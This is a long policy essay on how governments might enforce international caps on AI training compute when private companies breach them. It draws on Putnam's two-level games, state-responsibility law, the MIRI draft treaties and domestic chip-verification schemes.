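# When governments cannot stop their own firms and citizens from breaking international AI limits

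## What counts as an involuntary breach of an AI limit

An international AI limit is a rule between states that forbids or caps some kind of AI development, such as training a model above a set size. Governments would sign the rule, but private companies build most of the leading models, often on machines rented from other companies and sometimes in other countries. A government can therefore sign in good faith, try to comply, and still end up in breach because someone under its authority went ahead anyway. Political scientists call this involuntary defection, meaning that a state breaks an international promise because it cannot deliver on it at home.

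No binding limit on AI development was in force in early December 2026, so the following case is invented. A state signs an agreement under which nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its parliament ratifies the agreement and passes a law that covers every data centre on its territory. Eight months later, a former employee of a company headquartered in the capital tells a foreign newspaper that the company has trained a model with about twice the permitted number of operations. The company used 50,000 chips in a third country, rented under a contract in the name of a local subsidiary. The government declares that it knew nothing and opens an investigation. A rival state, which has held its own companies to the cap, must now decide whether to treat the breach as involuntary.

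Renting computing power overseas is a realistic route to a breach. In mid-November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Those restrictions are one country's export controls, not an agreed limit, but they address the same gap in control over rented computing power.

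### Compute, chips and weights

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights, using huge amounts of data, until the model's output improves. The total number of arithmetic operations in a training run is its training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers train these models on thousands of specialised chips connected in a data centre.

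US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 is a useful reference chip because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne. Its TPP is about 15,800, based on about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A training run gets perhaps 40% of that speed, so 50,000 H200s deliver about 2 × 10^19 useful operations per second, or about 2 × 10^26 in four months, which is the overshoot in the invented case.

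Running 10,000 chips for twenty months would give the same total. To check compliance with a training cap, an inspector therefore needs to know how long the chips ran and for whom, as well as how many there are. The total also doesn't depend on where the chips are. With remote access, the company's engineers can work in the home state while the chips run in the host state, the country where the data centre is.

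Besides training caps, people have proposed research bans and controls on model weights. A research ban would forbid work on particular methods, such as getting more capability out of the same compute or building systems that improve themselves. Such work can need far fewer machines than a large training run, and a researcher can carry the results abroad in their head. Controls on weights would require developers to guard the finished model or forbid them to publish it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model, and no government can recall a copy once it has spread. A leak may take an afternoon, whereas breaching a training cap takes months, which gives an enforcer some chance to interrupt it.

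### Promises broken and promises that could not be kept

The idea of involuntary defection comes from *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988). Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, pictured a national leader as playing at two tables at once, with foreign counterparts at one and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers at the other. Negotiators reach a tentative deal at the international table (Level I), and each then needs it accepted at home (Level II). Putnam called the full set of deals that the people at home would accept the "win-set". A deal can succeed only if it falls inside both sides' win-sets, and the smaller those sets are, the greater the risk that one side fails to do what it agreed to.

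Putnam distinguished voluntary from involuntary defection. Voluntary defection, which game theorists had mostly studied, is "reneging by a rational egoist in the absence of enforceable contracts". Defection is involuntary when someone cannot deliver "because of failed ratification". In one of his examples, US negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, but Congress then declined to give it up. In another, Japan's Prime Minister Sato made President Nixon a promise about textiles but could not carry it out.

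Putnam's cases were failures of ratification, while the invented case is a failure of enforcement after ratification. The difference matters because when a legislature votes a treaty down, everyone sees it, usually before the other side has given much away. The company's training run was secret, and by the time the rival learned of it, the rival had held back for eight months and the model already existed.

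Putnam connected the two by using "ratification" for any domestic process needed to endorse *or implement* a deal. He gave the example of labour unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. This is similar to a company refusing to obey a training cap, except that the unions want the government to notice, while the company in the invented case was counting on the government not noticing.

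This theory relies largely on uncertainty to explain failed ratification. Putnam remarked in a footnote that negotiators who knew the win-sets for certain would never bring home a deal that was bound to fail. Later formal versions of the model also find that incomplete information about what domestic actors want is crucial to explaining failed ratification. In these models, polling constituents beforehand may not solve the problem, because they may answer strategically and tie the negotiators' hands further. By the same logic, a government that asks its AI companies what cap they could accept gives them a reason to exaggerate their objections. It would also learn little about which of them will cheat.

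Weakness at home can even help a government negotiate. Putnam, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that a negotiator with a small win-set can get better terms by pleading that the legislature would never accept more. Similarly, a government that insists it cannot police its companies' foreign subsidiaries may win an AI treaty that does not require it to. Any company could then use the exemption, and so could the government.

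### Failed control, tolerated breach and state-directed breach

"Involuntary" covers too much ground to be useful on its own. The invented case can have at least three different histories behind it.

In one case, the government did what it reasonably could. It passed the law, inspected domestic data centres and asked companies to declare their large training runs, but this company lied. This is **failed control**, a private breach that the government tried in good faith to prevent.

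In another, an official in the industry ministry heard about the foreign contract in the third month and did nothing. Or nobody in the ministry heard about it, because the ministry deliberately never used its power to ask companies about chips they rented abroad. Either way, this is a **tolerated breach**, one that the government knew about, or avoided knowing about, and let happen.

The last case is a **state-directed breach** no matter whose engineers did the work, because a state investment fund paid the rent or the defence ministry asked for the model.

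When a breach is first reported, a rival government cannot tell whether the state directed it, tolerated it or honestly tried to prevent it. In each case the rival sees a company, a subsidiary, a large number of chips and a denial. Investigation may later distinguish the three, but toleration is the hardest to identify because it leaves the least evidence. A directed breach needs orders and money, which tend to leave records that an intelligence service or a defector can find. Honest enforcement also leaves records, such as inspection reports, fines and prosecutions, and the government has every reason to produce them. Toleration consists mostly of inaction and may leave no documents at all. An inspectorate of six people, for example, could reflect a poor country's budget or a deliberate choice to stay ignorant.

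It is also hard to say who tolerated the breach. Putnam complained that scholars write about "the state" as if it were unified, although top officials disagree on nearly every important issue. He suggested treating the word as a plural. An industry ministry may know about the contract while the treaty office does not, in which case a diplomat who denies the breach is telling the truth. Any rule for classifying breaches has to specify whose knowledge counts as the government's, and that choice will be partly arbitrary.

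A breach can also change class. If the government in the invented case learns the facts and then does nothing for a year, its failed control has become toleration. A government that looked away and later prosecutes under foreign pressure still tolerated the breach, so the change does not work in reverse. Observers may therefore learn more about a government from its conduct in the months after discovery than from its conduct in the months before.

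### Why good faith does not reassure a rival

A state that fears cheating worries about both its partner's intentions and the model itself, and an honest partner relieves only the first worry. An unlawfully large model may give its owner a military or economic advantage, or endanger everyone, even if the government tried to prevent it. Putnam wrote that involuntary defection, and even the fear of it, "can be just as fatal to prospects for cooperation" as the voluntary kind. He cited West German officials who held back from economic coordination with the United States from 1985 to 1987. They feared that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to cut its budget deficit, however sincerely it promised to.

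The other worry is about inference. Putnam noted that the two kinds of defection can be hard to tell apart and that a shrewd negotiator might pass one off as the other. A little arithmetic shows how much damage that does. Suppose the rival starts out 80% confident that its partner is honest. Suppose also that an honest government with weak enforcement has a 30% chance in any year that a private breach comes to light, and that a cheating government working through private companies has a 60% chance. These figures are made up, but the structure is general. If *p* is the prior confidence in honesty, *f* the honest government's chance of a visible breach and *c* the cheat's, then confidence after a breach is

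*pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*c*).

With the numbers above, the probability that a partner seen breaching the treaty is honest is 0.24 / 0.36, or about 67%. The rival has learned little from the breach about whether the partner is cheating. The partner is probably honest, so retaliation is hard to justify, but a one in three chance of cheating is too high to ignore. A partner that is cheating benefits from this uncertainty.

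If the honest government enforces well enough to lower its own chance of a visible breach to 5%, a breach cuts the rival's confidence from 80% to 25%. Good enforcement at home thus prevents most breaches and makes it harder for a dishonest government to pass off its breaches as involuntary. But a well-run state that suffers a single unlucky breach will look guilty, so it will need some way to show its records to people who have reason to doubt them.

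The risk of involuntary breaches matters even before one occurs. A government that expects its partner's companies to escape control may refuse to sign, or it may sign and keep its own large training project ready to restart. The partner will see those preparations and may suspect that the government plans to break the agreement.

Putnam's main case turned out better. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Carter promised to free US oil prices. The other governments worried openly about whether Carter could deliver. American officials therefore worked to persuade them that domestic politics limited what he could promise, but that he could carry out what he did promise. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted, and he still kept his word. The lesson for governments negotiating an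 AI limit is probably to promise less and prove that they can deliver it. The comparison is limited, however, because oil prices are public and other governments could see whether Carter had freed them.

### Two readings of non-compliance

In the 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about whether others should assume that a state that breaks a treaty was unable or unwilling to comply. The same argument applies almost unchanged to AI limits.

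Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign and that calculated violations are uncommon. They traced much non-compliance to unclear treaty language, governments' limited capacity, and the time a society needs to make the changes a treaty requires. They also noted that many regulatory treaties formally bind states but aim to change the conduct of companies and individuals, and that passing a law is only the first step in building an apparatus that can do so. They recommended clearer rules, more openness, help in settling disputes and technical assistance, and they put little faith in sanctions.

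A training cap would be open to many disputes over interpretation. States could disagree about whether it counts later rounds of training on a finished model, which company is responsible for a run when two companies each do half, and whether the home state's promise covers a company's foreign subsidiary. A company could exceed the cap on one reading and respect it on another, and its government could sincerely hold the second view.

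In their reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was generally good but disputed what this proved. Their central idea was the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement to hold. States that are unwilling or unable to provide that enforcement tend to choose shallow agreements, which are easy to keep. Compliance will then be high and punishments few, even if a deeper agreement would need punishment to hold.

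The second argument has more force for AI limits. A cap set well above anything companies plan to train would have an excellent compliance record but change nothing. To matter, a cap would have to be low enough that companies give up models they very much want to build and governments forgo the benefits of those models. That would be a deep agreement by any standard, so the good compliance record of easier treaties gives little reason to expect compliance with it.

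Still, Chayes and Chayes are right about failed control, where the problem is a lack of capacity. Downs and his colleagues were concerned with what states gain by cheating, but a deeper agreement, such as one with a tighter cap, also gives companies more to gain by evading it. A government willing to enforce the cap then needs more inspectors to keep up. A state may therefore need both help and pressure, and which it needs more depends on the class of breach, which outsiders find hard to identify.

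### What the United States and China have agreed

As of early December 2026, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have no binding limit on AI development, so a company in either country can train a model of any size without breaking a promise between them. The two governments do have a dialogue and an agreed channel for reporting AI incidents, and they have talked a good deal about guardrails.

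The current talks date back to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and press reports at the time described an aim directly relevant to private breaches. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep non-state bad actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Semafor quoted Bessent speaking on CNBC about making sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

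The official texts do not confirm this. The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, soybeans, rare earths and two new trade bodies, but not AI. In the transcript published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), the spokesman confirmed that the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" but did not mention non-state actors. The evidence for the aim is what one American official said in an interview. Even taken at face value, the aim concerns outsiders who get hold of a model, which is the problem of leaked weights. It does not cover a company that builds too large a model of its own.

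*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost matching statements that the two governments published in September. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he also expected the two sides to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

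Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), has only a more general statement by Xi about guarding against AI's security risks and keeping it under human control. Neither version restricts which AI systems anyone may train.

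In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the think tank Asia Society doubted in mid-2026 that either government could enforce a limit if it signed one. It found that in both countries the people who know how to evaluate advanced models mostly lack authority, while the agencies with authority lack the expertise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from the leading American companies, but only under voluntary arrangements, and it has no say over their release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release.

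China has no single body that both specialises in the risks of advanced models and has power over the ministries involved. Its foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks but, according to Asia Society, lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the planning commission, the internet regulator, the police or the army. Chinese diplomats could therefore agree to a limit in good faith without controlling any of the agencies that would have to enforce it.

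## What a government promises when private developers do the work

A treaty binds the states that sign it, but most AI developers are private. If a treaty provided only that no party may train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a company trained one, the company's government might not be in breach. General international law would determine whether the government was responsible, and it is lenient towards governments when private companies do the training.

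The main statement of that law is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law. States never turned the articles into a treaty, but lawyers generally treat nearly all of them as customary law, which binds states even if they have signed nothing. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. Deciding whether conduct counts as the state's own is called attribution.

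### When a company's act counts as the state's

Article 4 attributes to the state the conduct of all its organs, including courts, legislatures and provincial governments. If an army laboratory or a provincial ministry trains a model that exceeds the limit, the state is in breach. Under Article 7, this holds even if the officials disobeyed orders.

Under Article 5, the acts of a body that is not a state organ also count as acts of the state when the body is using public powers given to it by law. Suppose a government authorises a private auditor to certify training runs. If the auditor knowingly certifies a false declaration, that counts as an act of the state, but if it trains an illegal model for its own profit, that does not, because it is not using its public powers.

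An ordinary AI company falls under neither article. Article 8 attributes its conduct to the state only if it acts on the state's instructions, or under the state's direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct". That last phrase sets a high bar, which the International Court of Justice had already applied in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for that support, but not for the contras' own violations of the laws of war. To establish responsibility for those violations, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place, not just that the contras depended on American support. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test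 of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use it for attributing such groups' acts to a state.

The *Nicaragua* test makes it hard to attribute a company's AI training run to a state. Even if a state lent the company money for its chips, supplied cheap electricity and bought most of its products, a run that broke the training cap would not be the state's act unless officials had directed that run.

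A state can also become responsible for private conduct after the fact if it "acknowledges and adopts" that conduct as its own, under Article 11. The standard example is the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. The court did not attribute the students' initial attack to Iran, but the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it. A government that discovers an illegal model might be tempted to keep it. Using the model quietly would probably not count as acknowledging and adopting the training run, so an AI agreement should specify that a government that keeps or uses such a model is responsible for the run that produced it.

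### The separate duty of due diligence

A state may be responsible for failing to prevent a private act, even when the act is not the state's own. The duty to prevent such acts is called due diligence, and the state's wrongful act is its failure to meet that duty.

The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved who laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because it found that the mines could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge and Albania had warned no one. The court said every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The location of the mines was not enough to establish that Albania knew about them, and it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But the court let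 Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, because Albania controlled the place where direct evidence would be.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had let private foreign companies build paper-pulp mills on the river between the two countries. The court explained that due diligence requires suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including monitoring of private operators. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult Argentina before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved Uruguay failed in its duty to prevent pollution. A state can therefore be found in breach of its procedural duties, which are easy to check against the record, even when the other side cannot prove negligence.

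Weak domestic law does not excuse a state that breaks an international commitment. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and Britain, which was neutral, ordered the ship's detention too late. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal in Geneva rejected Britain's argument that its laws had given it too little power to act, and awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other raiders. Under the modern rule, in Article 32 of the Commission's text, a state may not rely on its internal law to justify a failure to comply. If an American court struck down a ban on AI research as a violation of free speech, the United States would still be bound by its promise to enforce one, and the ruling would itself be an act of the state under Article 4.

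The Commission's excuse of force majeure would seldom help either. Article 23 covers an irresistible force or an unforeseen event that makes performance "materially impossible". It does not apply if the state contributed to the situation or accepted the risk of it. A state can easily foresee that companies will evade a costly cap.

These rules fit the three classes of breach fairly well. A state-directed breach is the state's own act, and a tolerated breach is a failure of due diligence. When control fails, the state may not be responsible under general law. If it is not, a rival has no legal basis for countermeasures, because Article 49 allows them only against a state responsible for a wrongful act.

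General international law also places few limits on training itself. The duties at issue in *Corfu Channel* and *Pulp Mills* protected ships and a river, respectively, but a training run may injure no other state while it is under way, so the agreement would have to make the run wrongful.

### Treaties that demand more

Under Article 55 of the Commission's text, special rules in a treaty take precedence over the general ones. This lets drafters set their own rules, and they have done so in several ways in earlier agreements.

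Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty goes furthest, making states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in. Most lawyers read it as making a company's conduct in space count as the state's own, without any need to prove that the state had effective control over the company.

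The clause doesn't define "national activities" or say which state is the "appropriate" one, which matters when companies operate across borders. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, after the US communications regulator had refused permission because the satellites might be too small to track. The regulator later settled with the company for $900,000. The United States had used its licensing system correctly, but the satellites still reached orbit. A company that rents chips abroad after its own government refuses a training permit would be doing much the same thing.

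Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and organisations) on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and to enact "penal legislation" to that effect. Each state must also extend that legislation to forbidden acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality", which covers people but not companies. If an AI agreement copied this clause, a home state would have to make it a crime for its citizens to run an illegal training project overseas, but would not have to prosecute the company that employed them. To cover a company's foreign subsidiaries, drafters would have to add companies to the clause and say whether a company's nationality depends on where it is registered, where it is managed or who owns it.

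The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is vaguer. Under Article IV, each state must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" forbidden work within its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". It doesn't expressly require states to pass criminal laws, and the convention has no inspection body to check what a state has done.

"Control anywhere" probably doesn't cover a data centre rented in another country. Rikhof and Cocan (2019) quote the International Law Commission's explanation that "control" refers to situations in which a state exercises jurisdiction in fact without having it in law, for example during an occupation or an unlawful annexation. On that reading, the word extends the promise to territory the state has seized, but not to machines that one of its companies has leased abroad.

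Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member, with no signature required. States must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors who make, acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must maintain domestic controls over related materials. A state that passes a sound law but has no inspectors to enforce it has not complied. But each government initially decides for itself which laws are appropriate and effective. The resolution also defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so the state's own programmes fall outside these duties. An AI version would need an additional rule for governments.

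### Result or effort

The drafter of any of these clauses must choose between two kinds of duty. Under an obligation of result, the state promises that no illegal run will happen and is in breach if one does. Under an obligation of conduct, it promises to make a proper effort to prevent such runs and is in breach only if the effort was poor.

A treaty's wording does not always settle whether a state has promised a result or only an effort. The Genocide Convention obliges states "to prevent" genocide, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice read that as a duty to use all means reasonably available, not a duty to succeed. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea likewise found that the duty of states "to ensure" that the mining companies they sponsor follow the rules is an obligation of conduct. A drafter who wants a guarantee therefore has to spell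 it out, for instance by providing that a party is in breach if a run above the cap takes place on its territory, whatever steps it took to prevent the run.

Such an obligation of result would eventually put many honest members of a long-lived agreement in breach. In the earlier illustrative example, an honest government with weak enforcement has a 30% chance of a visible breach each year. If the years are independent, its chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. With strong enforcement and a 5% annual chance, the ten-year figure is still about 40%.

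An obligation of result, which would hold governments responsible for any violation by their firms or citizens, would also discourage them from looking for violations. An inspector who finds an illegal cluster of chips has produced evidence against his own government, so a minister may prefer fewer inspectors. Governments that had tried and failed to stop violations could then begin to tolerate them. Under an obligation of conduct, which requires governments to make reasonable efforts to prevent violations, the same discovery helps the government because it shows that its inspections work.

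A government that intends to cheat prefers an obligation of conduct. It can pass a good law, hire real inspectors and prosecute a few small companies every year, while steering the inspectors away from the company carrying out a prohibited training run. Its rival must then prove that officials knew of the run or directed it, and most of the proof is in the cheating government's own ministries. Under an obligation of result, the rival has to prove only that the run took place and where, and chips and electricity bills are easier to find than evidence of a conversation between a minister and a chief executive.

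Even so, a guarantee holds a cheating government liable but may not deter it. If every breach brings the same penalty, that penalty has to be mild enough for honest but unlucky governments to accept, and a cheating government may be willing to bear it to get the model.

A mix of the two kinds of obligation looks better than either alone. Once a government knows of a breach, it has the power to stop the run, report it by a deadline and surrender the model. Those duties deal with the danger from the model and can be obligations of result. Penalties can then take account of the government's good faith by depending on how well it had tried to prevent the breach.

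For penalties, the agreement could also require the government to prove its diligence with inspection records. *Corfu Channel* shows that a court will not shift the burden of proof simply because something happened on a state's territory, so the agreement would have to shift it explicitly. Poor states would find this difficult, since they may have tried honestly but kept few records. The seabed chamber faced a similar problem and held rich and poor states to the same general standard, because companies would otherwise register wherever the rules were weakest. An AI agreement has at least as much reason to do the same, since companies can easily rent chips elsewhere, but it should then include help with enforcement for poorer members.

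### What the two fullest AI drafts require

Two published drafts show how people who want a strict AI limit would write these duties. Both are connected to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. The longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from MIRI's technical governance team. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its writers say they are "not well-versed in international law".

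Both texts would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the cap in the invented case, and would place clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The duties concerning private actors are nearly the same in both, and the table uses the MIRI agreement's wording.

| Article | What the state promises about private actors | Form of the duty |
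|---|---|---|
| I | It "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction | No qualification |
| IV | It will "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the cap; it reports runs above 10^22 operations in advance; it reports and halts any unlawful run it discovers | No qualification |
| V | It "ensures" that large clusters are in declared facilities; it makes "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and detect new clusters | Mixed |
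| VIII | It monitors some AI research and "prohibits and prevents" other research by any entity within its jurisdiction | No qualification |
| IX | It gives a domestic agency power to penalise forbidden research and passes any laws needed for that | Specific legislation |
| X | It forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and treats contract terms that would silence them as void | Specific legislation |

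Most rows contain no qualification, but the duties in them may still not be guarantees. Judges have read "prevents" and "ensures" elsewhere as duties of effort, and a government could argue that it has not "permitted" a run it never knew about. Article V, however, uses "ensures" in one paragraph and "reasonable efforts" in the next, which suggests that the first is meant to be stricter. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say they used the softer wording because private citizens might assemble a cluster from loose chips. They chose not to require registration of every chip because they expected few to be unaccounted for. So the draft allows for some failures of control, but only for small clusters.

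Article IX expressly requires states to penalize forbidden research severely enough to deter it. The articles on training and chips have no matching requirement, though a state could hardly ban training by private companies without passing a law. For the United States, the MIRI team points to the statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and to the Clean Air Act amendments that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. It also suggests that the government could take over privately owned chips through eminent domain, the power to seize property for public use with compensation. An agreement that depends on companies obeying the training cap would do better to require criminal or heavy civil penalties for exceeding it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons.

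#### A breach that the state did not order

Neither draft has a rule of attribution or a separate procedure for a breach by a company acting against its government's wishes. In an appendix on locating chips, Scher and colleagues distinguish clusters that the authorities "accidentally overlooked" from clusters that a state "deliberately concealed", and they consider concealment the more serious worry. The articles on consequences don't make this distinction.

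Under Article XI of both drafts, a state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the agreement's executive council then finds a violation, it may demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The council could consider the government's knowledge and effort when choosing among these, but the article does not require it to, so even an honest government would have no right to insist on it.

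Article XII goes further by allowing Protective Actions, which can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, but they may target "a State or other actor". Article II also presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. A state that signs therefore accepts in advance that another party might destroy a private data centre on its soil, and agrees not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. The Commission's Article 50, by contrast, forbids countermeasures that involve force. The agreement's premise is that if superintelligence would kill everyone, it doesn't matter who ordered the training run. That justifies stopping the run, but not imposing the same sanctions afterwards on a government that was deceived and on one that lied.

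Article IV's duty to report and halt an illegal run is the closest either draft comes to a procedure for when a government's controls fail. It sets no deadline and does not protect a government that reports, even though the report could give the council proof of that government's own violation. A government that found an illegal run shortly after it ended would have good reason to stay silent and hope nobody else noticed. A short deadline, combined with a promise to count prompt reporting in the government's favour, would make it safer to report.

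The two drafts differ most in who decides. The MIRI agreement's council starts with two members, the United States and China, and "proactive" decisions need both of them. Either could block a challenge inspection, which expressly requires consensus. If findings of violation count as proactive decisions, either could also block a finding against its own companies. The other could then only act alone under Article XII. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has a council of 15 that decides these matters by majority, so a great power could be outvoted. That is fairer to smaller states but may be less likely to attract the United States and China, whose companies matter most.

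Finally, both drafts tie the training ban to entities within a state's "jurisdiction" without defining the word. States commonly claim the right to legislate for their citizens and companies abroad, but they can't send police or inspectors there without the host state's consent. Scher and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a note on research, using the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. They want each of the three states to answer for its own part, and Article VIII achieves this by forbidding states to fund, host or otherwise assist banned research. Article IV has no such list for training. If the invented company's subsidiary rents its 50,000 chips in a country that has signed, that country should catch the run because it has a duty to monitor clusters. If the country has not signed, whether the parent company's home state must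 stop the run depends on whether a foreign subsidiary is "within the jurisdiction" of that state, and its government could deny this in good faith.

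## Keeping developers at home within a training limit

A government faces few questions of jurisdiction when a domestic company trains its models at home. It can make the company declare its machines, send inspectors into the building and prosecute the directors. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verifying AI agreements points out that domestic companies also tend to be less willing to break the law than a rival state. A government may therefore need simpler checks at home than an international inspectorate would.

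The size of the job depends on how many chips a breach takes. Assume the invented case's cap of 10^26 operations, the same 40% utilisation, and Nvidia's H100, which has the same 16-bit speed as the H200. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one H100 contributes

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 operations,

so the run needs roughly 29,000 of them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the chips cost around $900 million. Few companies own that many, and an official could telephone all of them in an afternoon.

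### Controls on chips and training runs

The simplest control is a register of large chip clusters, in which owners declare where their chips are, how many they have and who operates them. Officials can compare the declarations with chipmakers' sales records, which should expose a company that buys 29,000 chips and declares none. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres never train AI and only a few companies make the best chips. A register does not show what declared chips are doing, and it omits smuggled chips and any cluster below the registration size.

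Governments can easily set that size too high. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report plans for training runs above 10^26 operations (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). It also required them to report clusters, but only those capable of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, which is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. A company could have carried out a reportable run on a cluster less than a third of that size. MIRI's draft agreement sets the size at 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach the draft's training cap of 10^24 operations. That leaves a wide margin, but it means registering a great many small owners.

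A government can also require companies to give notice before a large run, or to wait for a licence. Notice helps mostly with companies that want to comply, because officials can settle disputes, such as whether two linked runs count as one, before the company spends money on the run. Licensing lets officials refuse a run. It also makes prosecution easier, because running without a licence is itself an offence and prosecutors don't have to prove that the total exceeded the cap. Neither requirement stops a company that files nothing. Because companies extend runs that are going well, the licensing threshold should probably be well below the cap. If it were a tenth of the cap, or 10^25 operations, a company would need a licence for any run at least as large as 2,900 H100s running for 100 days.

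Officials need data centres to report how registered chips are used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme. Each company would log every job, recording who ran it, on which chips, for how long, and details such as the code and data or the model involved. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by purpose, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In one illustrative disclosure, 64% of a company's computing goes to research that makes its models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already does some of this voluntarily. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it reports how it allocates its computing power and says it plans to bring in outside evaluators.

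Dean and Larsen designed their scheme to verify a slowdown in AI research as a whole, and they think its basic version could not withstand determined cheating. They argue that extra measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for a slowdown, but it is poorly suited to a cap on single training runs. A company with 500,000 H100s could use 6% of them, or 30,000 chips, to break the cap in 100 days without changing the published totals.

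Inspectors can narrow that gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that a company has described its declared uses of chips accurately and checking that it has no undeclared uses. For declared uses, inspectors could re-run a sample of logged jobs on machines they trust, tap the network between chips, or measure a building's power use and compare it with the logs. Much of the equipment for this still needs development and testing. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are available now, though how well they work depends on how many employees know of the breach and how loyal they are. A visit that only counts chips has limited value, because a cluster looks much the same before and after an illegal training run.

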